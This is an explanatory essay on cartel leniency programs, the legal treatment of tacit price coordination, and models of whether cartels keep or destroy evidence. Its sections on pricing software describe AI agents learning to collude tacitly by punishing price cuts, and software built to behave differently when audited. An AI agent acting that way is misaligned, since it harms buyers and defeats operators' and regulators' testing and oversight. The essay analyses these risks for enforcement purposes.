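# Tacit coordination and the limits of leniency offers, from cartels to AI agents

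## What a leniency offer buys from a cartel member

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, for example by fixing prices, restricting output or choosing which of them will win a tender. They aim to keep prices above the competitive price, which is the price sellers would set if each maximised its profit in a single round without considering later ones. The United States and the European Union both ban cartels and fine the companies involved. American courts can also send executives to prison.

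Members of a cartel in the ordinary sense collude explicitly, by communicating directly and reaching an understanding. EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026) describes a recent example. From March 2019 to March 2023, the three largest fragrance producers, Firmenich, Givaudan and International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), told each other about price increases and negotiating tactics in their dealings with Unilever, the biggest buyer of consumer fragrances. They also agreed not to actively recruit each other's staff on the Unilever account.

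Prices can stay high without any contact of this sort. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each learn that the other matches every price cut within the hour, so both may leave their prices unchanged without either having proposed it. This is tacit coordination, in which each participant acts on what it expects the others to do, without communicating an agreement. Competition law reaches explicit collusion far more easily than tacit coordination.

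A leniency offer promises reduced punishment, or none, to a participant in forbidden coordination who reports it. Usually only the first to report gets the full benefit. The United States has made such offers to cartel members since 1978 and the EU since 1996. Harrington and Chang (2012), in *Endogenous Antitrust Enforcement in the Presence of a Corporate Leniency Program*, counted more than 50 countries and jurisdictions with a program. Whether the same offer could work on firms or AI agents that coordinate without an agreement depends on what it gets from an ordinary cartel member.

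### Why a cartel is fragile

Each member of a cartel would gain by charging a little less than the agreed price while the others stick to it. No court will enforce the agreement, so the members have to enforce it themselves. They need a way to settle the terms, a way to see whether everyone is keeping to them, and a way to punish cheats. The obvious punishment is to go back to competing.

Harrington and Chang's model has this structure, and a stripped-down version of it shows what the punishment has to achieve. Suppose each firm earns 1 per period when all collude and α (less than 1) when all compete, while a firm that undercuts the others earns η (more than 1) for one period. Suppose also that cheating ends the cartel for good, and leave out fines. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to the same profit today. The firm keeps to the agreement only if

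1/(1 − δ) ≥ η + δα/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ (η − 1)/(η − α).

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and the cheapest seller wins the whole market. Then η = n and α = 0, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/n. Two firms can collude if they value next period's profit at least half as much as today's, while five firms must value it at least four-fifths as much. If the others take several periods to notice the undercutting, the cheating firm collects η in each of those periods and the condition gets harder to meet, which is why cartels put effort into monitoring.

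That inequality has no term for communication, so firms that reached a high price by trial and error face the same trade-off and can sustain the price in the same way. Talking helps mainly at the start, when firms have to pick one price out of many, and later, when a firm has lost an order and wants to know whether a rival cheated. Givaudan and IFF, for instance, told each other how negotiations with some of their customers stood, which neither could have learned from a price list. But talking also leaves traces. Some are hard evidence, meaning records such as messages or minutes that prove the coordination without relying on anyone's word. Others exist only in the participants' memories.

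### The terms of the offer

The American program took roughly its present shape in 1993, and its current terms are in the Justice Department's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors. The program offers two types of leniency. Type A is for a company that reports before the department's Antitrust Division has opened an investigation or heard about the conduct from anyone else. The company escapes criminal charges, and so do its current directors, officers and employees if they cooperate. Type B is for a company that reports too late for Type A. The company must be the first to qualify, the Division must still lack evidence likely to convict it, and the Division has discretion over whether to protect its staff. Under either type, the company must report promptly once it discovers the conduct, confess as a company, cooperate throughout and do its best to repay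 those it harmed. A company that coerced others into the cartel, or was clearly its leader or originator, is ineligible.

An applicant can hold its place in line with a "marker", and the Division gives out only one per conspiracy. To get it, a company has to identify itself and the product, and report that it has found some information or evidence of a violation. Companies therefore compete to call first. The one that gets the marker can supply proof later, but must do so to receive leniency. These rules still apply after the department issued a uniform self-disclosure policy for corporate crime in March 2026, because that policy exempts antitrust, according to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

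Officially, the second applicant for leniency in the United States gets nothing, but in practice it can bargain for a lower fine. *Corporate Leniency Programs and the Role of the Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2006) gives the example of Hoffmann-La Roche in the vitamins cartel. The company faced a guideline fine of $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion and negotiated it down to $500 million in return for pleading guilty and cooperating.

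According to the European Commission's *Leniency*, the first cartel member to bring enough information to start an investigation pays no fine. Later applicants can earn a reduction if their evidence has "significant added value": 30 to 50% for the first of them, 20 to 30% for the second and up to 20% for any others. The program covers secret dealings between competitors but not restraints between a supplier and its customers.

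The International Competition Network's *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Template* (2020) summarizes the EU rules, including what the Commission expects from a leniency applicant. A firm applying for immunity submits a statement that describes the arrangement and names the other firms and the individuals involved, along with any other evidence it has. This material must enable the Commission to carry out a targeted inspection or, if it has already inspected, to establish the infringement. The Commission judges the added value of later submissions by how far their nature and detail strengthen its ability to prove the case. A firm that destroyed or concealed evidence while considering an application loses its claim to leniency. A firm that coerced others into the cartel cannot get immunity but can still get a reduction.

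The American authority gives full immunity to the first firm that qualifies and negotiates with the rest, while the European one publishes the fine reductions that later applicants can expect. In both systems, a firm with immunity can still be liable for damages. Its customers can still sue in Europe, and Mondaq's *No Blankets Allowed* reports that the Commission's cartel chief, Maria Jaspers, has opposed a British proposal to lift that liability. In the United States, a 2004 statute cut a successful applicant's exposure from triple damages to single damages.

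### Proof, distrust and deterrence

Harrington separates four ways leniency can hurt cartels. It can help an authority prosecute, detect, destabilise and deter them. Prosecution and detection both depend on information from inside the cartel, which the Antitrust Division badly needed. Harrington cites Hay and Kelley's study of 49 American price-fixing cases from 1963 to 1972, only two of which began with an investigation by the Division itself.

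The value of an insider's report depends on the evidence that supports it. Harrington considers a first witness very valuable, especially one who brings concrete evidence. Without documents or a second witness, though, a trial may come down to one firm's word against the denials of several others. He doubts that a third witness adds much, but Jaspers, speaking some twenty years later, said that the Commission often needs several applicants to substantiate a case. Both agree that a confession alone may not be enough.

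It is less clear how well leniency works as a way to detect cartels. A firm that reports gives up its collusive profit, and if the authority suspects nothing, the firm has little to fear from staying quiet. Harrington thought that something usually has to change inside a firm before it reports. When Clariant bought the Hoechst chemicals business, its managers discovered that the business was part of a cartel in monochloroacetic acid, and they told the American and European authorities. Harrington also warned that nobody had properly documented how often firms make such unprompted reports.

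The Commission opened the fragrance case on its own initiative, and all three producers applied for leniency after inspectors had arrived at their premises. The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms* (2026) reports fines of €252.4 million for Givaudan, €137.7 million for Firmenich and €81.9 million for IFF, after reductions for cooperation and a standard 10% for settling. In return for leniency, the Commission got help proving a cartel it had already found. Immunity had been on offer for four years before that, but no member's application had ended the cartel. This is only one case, and cartels that disbanded or never formed because of leniency do not make the news.

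A leniency offer also creates distrust among cartel members. A member that expects a partner to report has a reason to report first, even if the authority knows nothing yet. Officials encourage this distrust. When the Justice Department added the duty of prompt reporting in 2022, Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division, spoke of "the costs of losing the race for leniency" in the department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers*. Harrington suggested going further and approaching members privately, one at a time, so that a firm that had not been approached would wonder whether others had.

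Deterrence is presumably what a legislator wants most, and it is the hardest of these effects to establish. Leniency raises the expected penalty for most members but lowers it for the one that gets leniency, and firms can factor in that discount when they plan a cartel. Leniency can even help keep a cartel together. Harrington describes work with Chen in which a firm tempted to undercut the others holds back because it realises that the cartel would then collapse and somebody would report it. Harrington and Chang add that if leniency cases take as much work as others and penalties are low, they crowd out the authority's other investigations, and the share of industries with a cartel can rise. The more stable cartels benefit, since they worry more about detection from outside than about a race between members to report.

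The data available to Harrington and Chang did not settle whether leniency programs reduce the number of cartels. Miller found evidence that the 1993 American reform lowered the underlying rate of cartels. Brenner found no sign that the EU's 1996 program had made collusion harder, but his data ended shortly after the program was revised in 2002. In laboratory experiments, fewer cartels generally formed under leniency, though in some the cartels that did form charged higher prices. Counting leniency applications does not help answer the question, because a program that deterred every cartel would receive none.

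### Two firms and a race

A small example with invented numbers shows how distrust affects the decision to report. Two firms, A and B, have been colluding, and each must decide whether to report without knowing what the other will do. The fine is 100. Continued collusion is worth 20 to each firm, and if neither reports, the authority still has a 0.1 chance of convicting them both. A report ends the collusion, gives the first reporter immunity, and convicts the other firm with probability e, here 0.9.

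If both firms stay silent, each keeps the 20 and runs a one-in-ten risk of the fine, so each expects 20 − 10 = 10. A firm that reports alone gets 0, because it pays no fine and earns no more collusive profit. The other firm expects −0.9 × 100 = −90. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects half of 0 plus half of −90, or −45. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
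|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | −90, 0 |
| **A reports** | 0, −90 | −45, −45 |

If A is sure that B will stay silent, A should stay silent too, since 10 beats 0. If A is sure that B will report, A should report, since −45 beats −90. The same holds for B. Joint silence and joint reporting are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. Harrington calls this a coordination game. He describes cartel members as waiting while they think the others are waiting, and racing to report as soon as they think another member is about to.

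Both firms prefer joint silence, but silence is much riskier than reporting. Let q be the probability A assigns to B reporting. Silence is then worth 10 − 100q to A, and reporting is worth −45q, so reporting is better whenever q is above 10/55, or about 18%. Even if A thinks B is 80% likely to stay silent, A does better by reporting, because staying silent when B reports costs A 45, while reporting when B would have stayed silent costs it only 10.

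The example slightly overstates the value of the offer, since an immune firm may still owe damages to its customers. If those damages come to 5, the threshold rises from 18% to about 26%. Harrington also points out that employees who come forward may lose bonuses, promotion or their jobs, which could deter them from reporting even when it would benefit the company.

A firm's choice also depends on how likely the authority is to win without help. Once that chance passes 0.2, joint silence is worth less than 0, so a firm would rather report even if it trusts its partner completely, and the firms are left only with a race to report first. An inspection can cause this shift immediately, because it raises the risk of conviction and usually ends the collusive profit too. This fits the behaviour of the fragrance producers, who stayed silent for four years and then filed three leniency applications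 after the raid.

Short of that point, the offer works by making each firm afraid of reporting second. A has reason to fear B only to the extent that B has convincing evidence to hand over, so the strength of that fear depends on e. In Harrington and Chang's model, a single report makes every member's conviction certain, which amounts to setting e at 1. Here a report raises the chance of conviction from 0.1 to 0.9, and that rise is its evidential value. The −90 for the firm left behind is the fine multiplied by e, and the −45 is half of that, while the 10 for joint silence does not depend on e.

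## Three ways of having nothing to confess

The two firms in the example had broken the law, knew it, and could help an authority prove it. A leniency offer does not work if there is no offence, if there is no evidence, or if the participant does not know that it is coordinating, and the calculation fails at a different step in each case.

If the conduct is lawful, the fine of 100 drops out of the table. Each firm keeps earning its 20, and neither has anything to fear if the other talks to the authority, so immunity has nothing to protect them from. No court would convict them even with complete records of the conduct. The rules have to change, either by making the conduct an offence or by restricting it in a way that does not depend on guilt.

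Suppose instead that the conduct is illegal and the firm knows it, but its report would not make the authority more likely to convict the other firm. Then e falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A firm that stays silent while its partner reports now expects to lose 10 instead of 90, and if both report, each expects to lose 5. Reporting becomes the better choice only when a firm thinks its partner is more than 67% likely to report, compared with 18% in the original example. Even this overstates the appeal of reporting, because it assumes that the authority would give immunity for a report that adds so little. The remedy is better proof, which might come from a duty to keep records, surprise inspections or statistical tests of prices. People rarely have no evidence at all, though, because someone who remembers a meeting can testify about it.

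A participant that doesn't know about the coordination never has to decide whether to report it, so a larger reward or a heavier fine won't change what it does, and someone else has to look for the coordination. The leniency offer could not have influenced Clariant's managers, for instance, until they found the cartel in the business they had bought. An ignorant participant may even hold conclusive evidence in files that it has never read or would not understand.

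These gaps can occur together, and a remedy for one may have no effect on the others. For example, better record-keeping does not make lawful conduct punishable, and a firm can break a new prohibition without knowing it.

### Why tacit coordination is usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Judges have reduced this list to a single requirement, an agreement. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, collects the phrases judges use to define an agreement, including "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme". These phrases describe a shared state of mind and, read literally, might even cover petrol stations that match each other's price cuts.

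Some older rulings went quite far in that direction. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, describe *Interstate Circuit* (1939), in which a cinema operator wrote to film distributors demanding restrictions on cinemas that showed films after their first run. Each copy named all the distributors as addressees, and they complied. The Supreme Court thought it enough that each distributor knew it was being invited to join a common plan and then joined. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the courts found the leading cigarette makers guilty on mostly circumstantial evidence, including nearly identical prices from 1928 to 1940.

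The limit became clear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954). The Crest, a new cinema about six miles from downtown Baltimore, asked each of the big distributors for first-run films. All refused for much the same reasons: the Crest competed with the downtown cinemas and could draw only a fraction of their audience. The Crest's owner had no direct evidence of an agreement and lost before a jury. On appeal, it argued that the distributors' uniform refusals, together with their record of conspiring elsewhere, should have won it the case outright. The Court disagreed, holding that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behaviour, but that such behaviour does not conclusively prove one and is not an offence in itself.

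The same opinion uses the phrase "tacit or express" agreement, which can cause confusion. Firms can apparently agree without saying so, and that is illegal. But firms that act alike, each fully aware of what the others are doing, have not necessarily agreed to anything.

In *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly*, Souter (2007) applied this distinction to the opening stage of a lawsuit. Telephone subscribers had sued the regional companies that inherited AT&T's local networks, alleging that each obstructed new competitors and stayed out of the others' territories. The Supreme Court threw the suit out. Souter reasoned that this conduct fitted independent self-interest as well as it fitted a conspiracy. Plaintiffs had to allege enough facts to suggest an agreement before they could put the defendants through discovery, the expensive process in which each side must hand over its internal documents.

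According to Chassang and Ortner, plaintiffs before *Twombly* often used suspicious public data to persuade a court to hear the case, then searched the defendants' files for proof. Now they need something that points to an agreement before they can see the files. An insider could provide it, but only if there was an agreement to describe.

In *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (Posner, 2015), the plaintiffs did get to see the defendants' files. Between 2005 and late 2008, the four big American mobile carriers raised the price of a single text message from about 5 cents to 20 cents while their costs fell, and customers sued. Three years of discovery produced two emails from Adrian Hurditch, who was involved in setting T-Mobile's prices. In one, he called the company's latest increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic", and the plaintiffs based almost their whole case on that email.

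Posner was unimpressed. Hurditch had also written that the other carriers were raising prices but that T-Mobile did not have to follow, which would have been odd if the companies had a deal. There was no evidence that he had ever communicated with anyone at a competitor. His emails described tacit collusion, the economists' term for tacit coordination on price, and Posner stated that this does not violate the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs lost without a trial. The Justice Department had investigated the same price increases and brought no case.

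A court record will rarely come closer than this to an insider's confession of tacit coordination. The plaintiffs had the emails, which used the word "collusive", and their writer, but neither helped their case. T-Mobile could not have traded those emails for leniency either, because they revealed nothing illegal.

### Europe's wider net

EU law reaches somewhat further. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as anticompetitive agreements. In its 1972 *Dyestuffs* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A firm that tells a rival about its pricing plans can fall under this prohibition even if the rival promises nothing in return.

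European law still requires some contact between firms. The court held in *Suiker Unie* (1975) that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and are likely to do, as long as it has no direct or indirect contact with them meant to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only when there is no other plausible explanation. So a European firm can confess to a conversation that an American court might not regard as an agreement, but two firms that only watch each other have broken neither European nor American law.

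Dunne (2020), in *Characterizing Hard Core Cartels Under Article 101 TFEU*, points out that Article 101 covers many kinds of coordination besides cartels, so some conduct is illegal and provable yet falls outside the leniency program.

### The dispute over agreement

The agreement requirement leaves buyers unprotected against tacit coordination, and scholars have argued for more than sixty years about whether it should. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Antitrust Division, defended the requirement in 1962. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996) described his approach as still influential.

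The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (1999), explains that sellers in a market with few sellers are wary of large price cuts because they expect their rivals to match them. Turner considered it ordinary business behaviour to take rivals' reactions into account in this way. He wrote, in a line that Souter quotes, that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy".

The best argument on his side is that a court would struggle to stop such pricing. Chassang and Ortner quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who thought it undesirable but close to impossible to remedy. A court can order firms to stop meeting, but it cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices as if it had no idea how its competitors would respond.

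Richard Posner took the other side in 1969, long before he decided the text messaging case. He argued that each seller has to choose to hold its price up when it could gain by undercutting, and that the threat of punishment can influence that choice like any other. He thought courts could infer tacit collusion from economic evidence and apply section 1 to it. As a judge in 2002, he restated the idea in contract terms, writing in a passage Harrington reproduces that a firm that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which the others accept by raising theirs. Even then, he conceded that courts were generally thought to require actual communication.

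Louis Kaplow, also of Harvard, made the most extensive case against the requirement in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013). He argued that buyers pay the same inflated price whether sellers set it by meeting in a hotel room or by watching each other's websites, so a law meant to protect buyers should treat both cases the same way. Kaplow also questioned whether courts can distinguish between them, because firms can communicate in so many ways that it is hard to say which should count. Harrington finds this second argument convincing.

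Posner's opinion in the text messaging case supports Kaplow, though Posner did not intend it to. He observed that having few sellers makes it easier to fix prices secretly, but also easier to keep them high without an agreement. The defendants could therefore point to the structure of their market as an innocent explanation for their prices, which makes the law weakest in markets where sellers have the least need to communicate.

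By then, Posner had changed his mind about the argument in his 1969 article, which Kaplow had praised. In the 2015 opinion, Posner wrote that tacit collusion "probably shouldn't be" illegal, and asked what price a seller should charge if it were. A seller might have to prove that its price only covered its costs plus a reasonable return, which would turn antitrust courts into something like utility regulators. A new firm that charged the going rate would be colluding as soon as it entered the market. Firms might even have to pursue each other's "sleepers", the loyal customers who never shop around, to show that they were competing hard enough.

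These are good objections to a ban on high prices, but weaker ones to a ban on the strategies that keep prices high. Harrington defines collusion as the use of such strategies, in which a firm rewards its rivals for pricing high and punishes them for pricing low. An entrant that charges the going rate is not necessarily doing either. A ban on these strategies is hard to enforce because they exist only in managers' heads, where no court can see them. On Harrington's account, evidence of communication matters because it gives an outsider some idea of what the managers were thinking.

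If he is right, the agreement requirement is really a rule about proof, and the case for it weakens wherever a court can observe strategies directly. Chassang and Ortner, by contrast, leave open whether judges insist on communication because they care about intent or because they fear punishing innocent firms. In the meantime, they suggest, an authority that sees suspiciously high prices but no conspiracy can try to make the market more competitive by other means, such as encouraging new firms to enter.

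### Hard cases

Petrol stations that match each other's prices are the clearest example of no offence. Drivers on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, sued several local stations over their high prices, and a federal appeals court ruled for the stations in 2011. *Tacit Agreement Under Sherman Act Section 1* (2017) states that mere interdependence is legal no matter how much it raises prices. Owners know when they are matching each other, and anyone can see the prices on their signs. But if two owners agreed on tomorrow's price by telephone, each would have something to report and a reason to worry that the other might report it first.

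A cartel that meets once and then stops talking is harder to classify. The meeting is an offence, and years of silence afterwards do not undo it. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice. The members know what they did, so the value of a report depends on how well the authority can corroborate it. One participant's account of the meeting is much more persuasive if all the firms raised their prices the following week. In the text messaging case, Posner discounted contacts at a trade association partly because the price increases came only after substantial lags. A cartel could therefore make its one meeting harder to prove by waiting to raise prices. The evidence also decays as people forget, and once the last manager who attended has left, there may be no one at the firm who knows that its pricing began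 with an agreement.

Executives who delete their messages are trying to leave no evidence, and they usually succeed only in part. They have still committed the offence and still know about it, so each can testify, and none can be certain that the others deleted their copies. The deletion can also be used as evidence against them. Hurditch had asked a colleague to delete several emails, and Posner accepted that if the purpose had been to hide a conspiracy, the plaintiffs would have been entitled to a jury instruction allowing the deletion to be treated as evidence of guilt. But he thought it equally plausible that Hurditch wanted the emails deleted because he had been rude about his bosses in them. T-Mobile's guidelines also did not require staff to keep such correspondence, and a duty to keep it would have made the deletion easier to interpret.

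In the last case, two firms use identical software that raises prices without being told to. Harrington describes a similar case in which two managers, neither aware of the other's plans, each buy a program that experiments with pricing rules and keeps those that earn the most. Both programs settle on rules that punish price cuts. Prices rise and the managers are delighted, but neither understands why. Simple programs have learned to do this in simulations, but Harrington leaves open how often it would happen in real markets.

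The managers do not know of any coordination. Harrington argues that under American law there is no offence either. The managers never reached an understanding with each other, and he doubts that a court would accept that two programs had. He quotes a 2017 Justice Department statement that firms which unknowingly buy the same pricing software may end up with aligned prices "even though they have reached no agreement". Others he cites reply that a program is the product of its programmers, who could build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington answers that compliance would only stop programs from communicating in ways forbidden to managers, so programs that coordinate through prices alone would still comply.

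A manager who later works out what the software is doing and leaves it running is in the same position as the petrol station owner, and still has no offence to report.

Evidence may be plentiful, however, because a program's strategy is written down, while a human manager's is hidden. Harrington proposes making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. An authority could then look for violations without needing a confession, by reading the code or by feeding the program different market data and observing what prices it sets. Chassang and Ortner like the idea but warn about enforcement. Complex software is hard to audit, and it can be written to behave differently when tested, as it was in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which kept emissions low in tests but not on the road.

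### When the operator makes the rules

The legal gap that protects the petrol stations need not protect a group of AI agents, because the company that runs them, unlike an antitrust authority, does not have to prove an agreement to a judge before it acts. It can forbid its agents to coordinate on price in any way, withhold the past price data they would need to punish each other, or replace an agent on mere suspicion. Courts hold back partly because a mistaken ruling would punish an innocent firm and discourage others from competing normally, whereas a company that wrongly replaces one of its own agents bears most of the harm itself.

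The operator still has to answer Posner's question about what a seller should charge. Chassang and Ortner offer one possible standard, calling a firm competitive if its price maximises its profit in the current period, given how the others are behaving. An operator could make this a rule and test it much as Harrington suggests, by showing an agent a made-up history in which a rival has just cut its price and checking whether the agent retaliates. The standard is imperfect because an agent can also fail it by honestly misjudging what its rivals will do.

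A vaguer rule, such as a ban on prices above the level the operator considers competitive, would create a new problem for leniency. Agents might break the rule without realising it, and an agent that did not know it had offended would have no reason to accept leniency.

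## Do cartel members keep or destroy their records?

A cartel member that fears a partner's report can try to make that report less convincing. In the two-firm example, the firms could stay silent more easily when a report had less evidence behind it. Leniency therefore seems to make cartels destroy evidence, since it gives each member a reason to fear the others' records.

This argument leaves out the reasons to keep records. A cartel may need them to function, and a member that wants leniency needs evidence to hand over.

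### What records do for a cartel

Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, point out that members have to agree on matters such as total output, each firm's share and who sells where, and then check that everyone complies. This is hard to do from memory. Members can use a running tally of sales to check whether a firm that exceeded its quota in March made up for it in April. If they don't keep one, they may disagree about whether anyone cheated, and the cartel can collapse if it punishes the wrong firm.

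The vitamins cartel of the 1990s needed frequent communication to organise its members' production and sales. Aubert and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kandori and Matsushima, in which firms may need to communicate to keep prices high when they cannot see each other's prices and have to guess them from their own sales. Petrol stations display their prices, so they have much less need to keep records.

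The same papers can be used to convict the firms that keep them. According to the International Competition Network's *Obstruction of Justice in Cartel Investigations* (2006), investigators can sometimes prove a case from a few documents, such as the "score sheets" on which a cartel tracks its members' compliance. Firms have kept such documents even when they could not trade them for a lower fine. Agisilaou's *Keep to Sustain or Keep to Exploit?* (2012) lists the European Commission's 1994 PVC decision among the cases in which inspectors found hard evidence, and the EU did not offer leniency until 1996.

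### A model of the choice

Agisilaou built a model to explain why firms do this. Two firms play the same game in every period. The authority announces its policy, and the firms decide whether to collude. If they collude, each has a copy of the same incriminating evidence. Each firm then decides whether to keep or destroy its copy, without seeing what the other does, and the authority investigates. The evidence loses its value at the end of the period, as a monthly score sheet might.

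Let π be a firm's profit from one period of collusion, F the fine, and p the chance that the authority convicts the firms without any records. If both firms keep their records, that chance rises to p + d. If either firm destroys its records, the cartel becomes harder to run and collapses with probability c, in which case both firms earn nothing and escape prosecution. In each period, a firm therefore expects

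π − (p + d)F if both keep their records, and (1 − c)(π − pF) if both destroy them.

Keeping the records is better when c(π − pF) > dF, or equivalently when p < π/F − d/c. Destroying them puts c(π − pF) of profit at risk and saves dF in expected fines. Without leniency, joint destruction is always stable, because a firm that keeps its copy after its partner has destroyed the other adds to the risk of conviction without making the cartel any safer. Joint keeping is often stable too, and when both are, Agisilaou assumes that the firms choose the more profitable one.

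Suppose the profit and the fine are both 100, the authority convicts with probability 0.1 without records and 0.3 with them, and a cartel without records collapses 30% of the time. Destroying the records costs each firm 0.3 × (100 − 10) = 27 and saves it 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the firms keep them. If the cartel would collapse only 10% of the time, the cost falls to 9 and the firms destroy the records. If the profit then triples to 300 and the fine doesn't change, the cost rises to 29 and the firms keep the records again.

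Firms therefore keep more evidence when profits are higher relative to fines, because they have more to lose if the cartel fails. Agisilaou states the opposite in the abstract, and again in the abstract of *On the Optimal Design of Leniency Programmes* (2013), the later thesis that includes the model. The abstracts appear to be mistaken, because the derivations and conclusions in both works agree with the formula.

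Under leniency, firms that kept their records can also choose to report before the authority investigates. The first to report pays nothing, and if both report at once, each expects to pay half the fine. Reporting together is therefore cheaper than staying silent when p + d is above one half. Below that level, the firms would not report, so leniency does not change whether they keep or destroy their records.

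Above that level, leniency can persuade firms to keep records they would otherwise have destroyed. Suppose the profit and the fine are again both 100, the authority convicts with probability 0.6 without records and 0.8 with them, and a cartel without records collapses 20% of the time. Without leniency, keeping the records is worth 20 per period and destroying them is worth 32. With leniency, keeping and reporting them is worth 50. In this model, leniency never persuades firms to destroy records, because it makes keeping them more valuable and does nothing for a firm that has destroyed them. According to Agisilaou's thesis, a larger discount on the fine strengthens the incentive to keep records.

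But a conviction risk of one half is very high. If a period is a year, a cartel facing that risk would have about one chance in a thousand of going undetected for ten years, which is how long Aubert and colleagues say the vitamins cartel lasted. The model therefore implies that, for most cartels, leniency makes no difference to record-keeping until an investigation is close.

### Evidence as a threat and as insurance

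Aubert and colleagues were puzzled that cartel members do not destroy evidence once they have finished communicating, and Agisilaou's thesis summarises their explanations. A firm with evidence can threaten to report any partner that undercuts it, which would leave the partner with the full fine. Keeping the evidence without using it can also reassure the others, since a firm about to undercut them would have good reason to report them at the same time. Both explanations depend on leniency, because without it a firm that reported its partner would be fined too.

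An employee may also keep a file to show that he was following orders, or to protect himself if the company tries to withhold his bonus or dismiss him. A company that destroys its records therefore cannot be sure it has destroyed them all. Aubert and colleagues argue that paying informants, rather than only forgiving them, would give firms and employees even more reason to collect and keep evidence.

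In the model by Aubert and colleagues, an authority cannot convict anyone without records, but in Agisilaou's it can win a case on indirect evidence such as suspicious prices. Agisilaou also assumes that records help firms run the cartel, which explains why firms kept them before leniency existed. In both models, firms have a reason to keep evidence when an authority rewards them for reporting.

### When leniency would lead to destruction

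Agisilaou's result about leniency depends on the odd assumption that the two firms can report each other, pay half the fine on average and go back to colluding in the next period. Aubert and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the authority will watch an industry closely forever once a firm reports. If reporting ends the cartel, leniency can make firms destroy their records.

In an example with invented numbers, the profit per period and the fine are both 100. A firm gives next period's profit half the weight of today's, so a steady income is worth twice its per-period amount. The authority convicts with probability 0.45 without records and 0.55 with them, and a cartel without records collapses 30% of the time. The table gives the total value to each firm.

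| What both firms do | If collusion resumes after a report | If a report ends collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records and stay silent | 90 | 90 |
| Destroy records | 77 | 77 |
| Keep records and report | 100 | 50 |

Without leniency, the firms keep their records, since keeping them yields 90 and destroying them yields 77. With leniency and Agisilaou's assumption, they keep them and report in every period. If a report instead ends the cartel, they would like to keep their records and stay silent, but a firm that reports alone earns 100 for the current period and pays no fine. Because 100 is more than the 90 from staying silent, neither firm can trust the other not to report. Reporting together would leave each with 50, so they do better to destroy the records and accept 77.

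A firm could still break that pact by secretly keeping a copy and reporting. In this example it would not, because the cartel might collapse first, so betrayal is worth only 70. But if the authority's chance of winning without records rises from 0.45 to 0.55, with records still adding 0.1, destruction is worth only 63 and betrayal is worth more. The firms can then rely on the pact only if each can check that the other has deleted everything. That would be difficult with messages, since copies can survive on other phones and in backups.

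Agisilaou assumes that one period's profit is at least as large as the fine, which keeps every cartel profitable. With heavier fines, a firm would be tempted to report even when the risk of conviction was lower, and more cartels would have reason to destroy their records.

Without leniency, a cartel that can run well without records has no reason to keep them and would destroy them. Its lack of records is therefore not evidence that leniency changed its behaviour. In Agisilaou's model, leniency can change such a cartel's behaviour only by leading it to keep records, and only if the authority is more likely than not to win its case without them.

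### Hidden, deleted or never written

Firms in these models can only keep or destroy the evidence, and they must choose before the authority investigates. Real firms can also hide it. Aubert and colleagues report that European cartel members kept incriminating documents at home in case inspectors searched their offices, and that the EU responded by letting the Commission search private homes. A hidden record is harder for inspectors to find, but the cartel can still consult it and its owner can still exchange it for leniency. These firms were adapting to office searches, and leniency gave them no reason to give up their own access to the documents.

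Firms can also wait until inspectors arrive to destroy records. The International Competition Network, whose members are competition authorities, collected accounts of officials who heard shredders running in a back room or smelled burning paper. At its 2005 workshop, none of the more than a hundred participants thought that suspects never obstruct investigations. Yet fifteen authorities that answered its questions had brought fewer than sixty obstruction cases in total over five years. Officials thought this was mostly because they could not prove what they suspected.

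Morgan Crucible, a British company whose American subsidiary fixed the prices of carbon brushes used in vehicles, pleaded guilty in the United States to destroying documents and to preparing a false script about the cartel's meetings for witnesses to use. The company paid $1 million for the obstruction, and its subsidiary paid $10 million for the price-fixing. The US was already offering leniency, but Morgan Crucible was responding to a grand jury investigation. It had warned another cartel member that the investigation could spread to Europe, where that member would face worse consequences.

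In 2005, South Korea's competition authority penalised seven people for destroying or removing evidence in three cartel cases, including four employees of a petrochemical company who smuggled documents out of the building during an inspection. Earlier that year, the maximum cartel fine had doubled from 5% to 10% of the related turnover, while the maximum penalty for obstruction was still 50 million won. The authority reasoned that companies now found it cheaper to risk being caught destroying evidence than to let inspectors find it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three cases and does not involve leniency.

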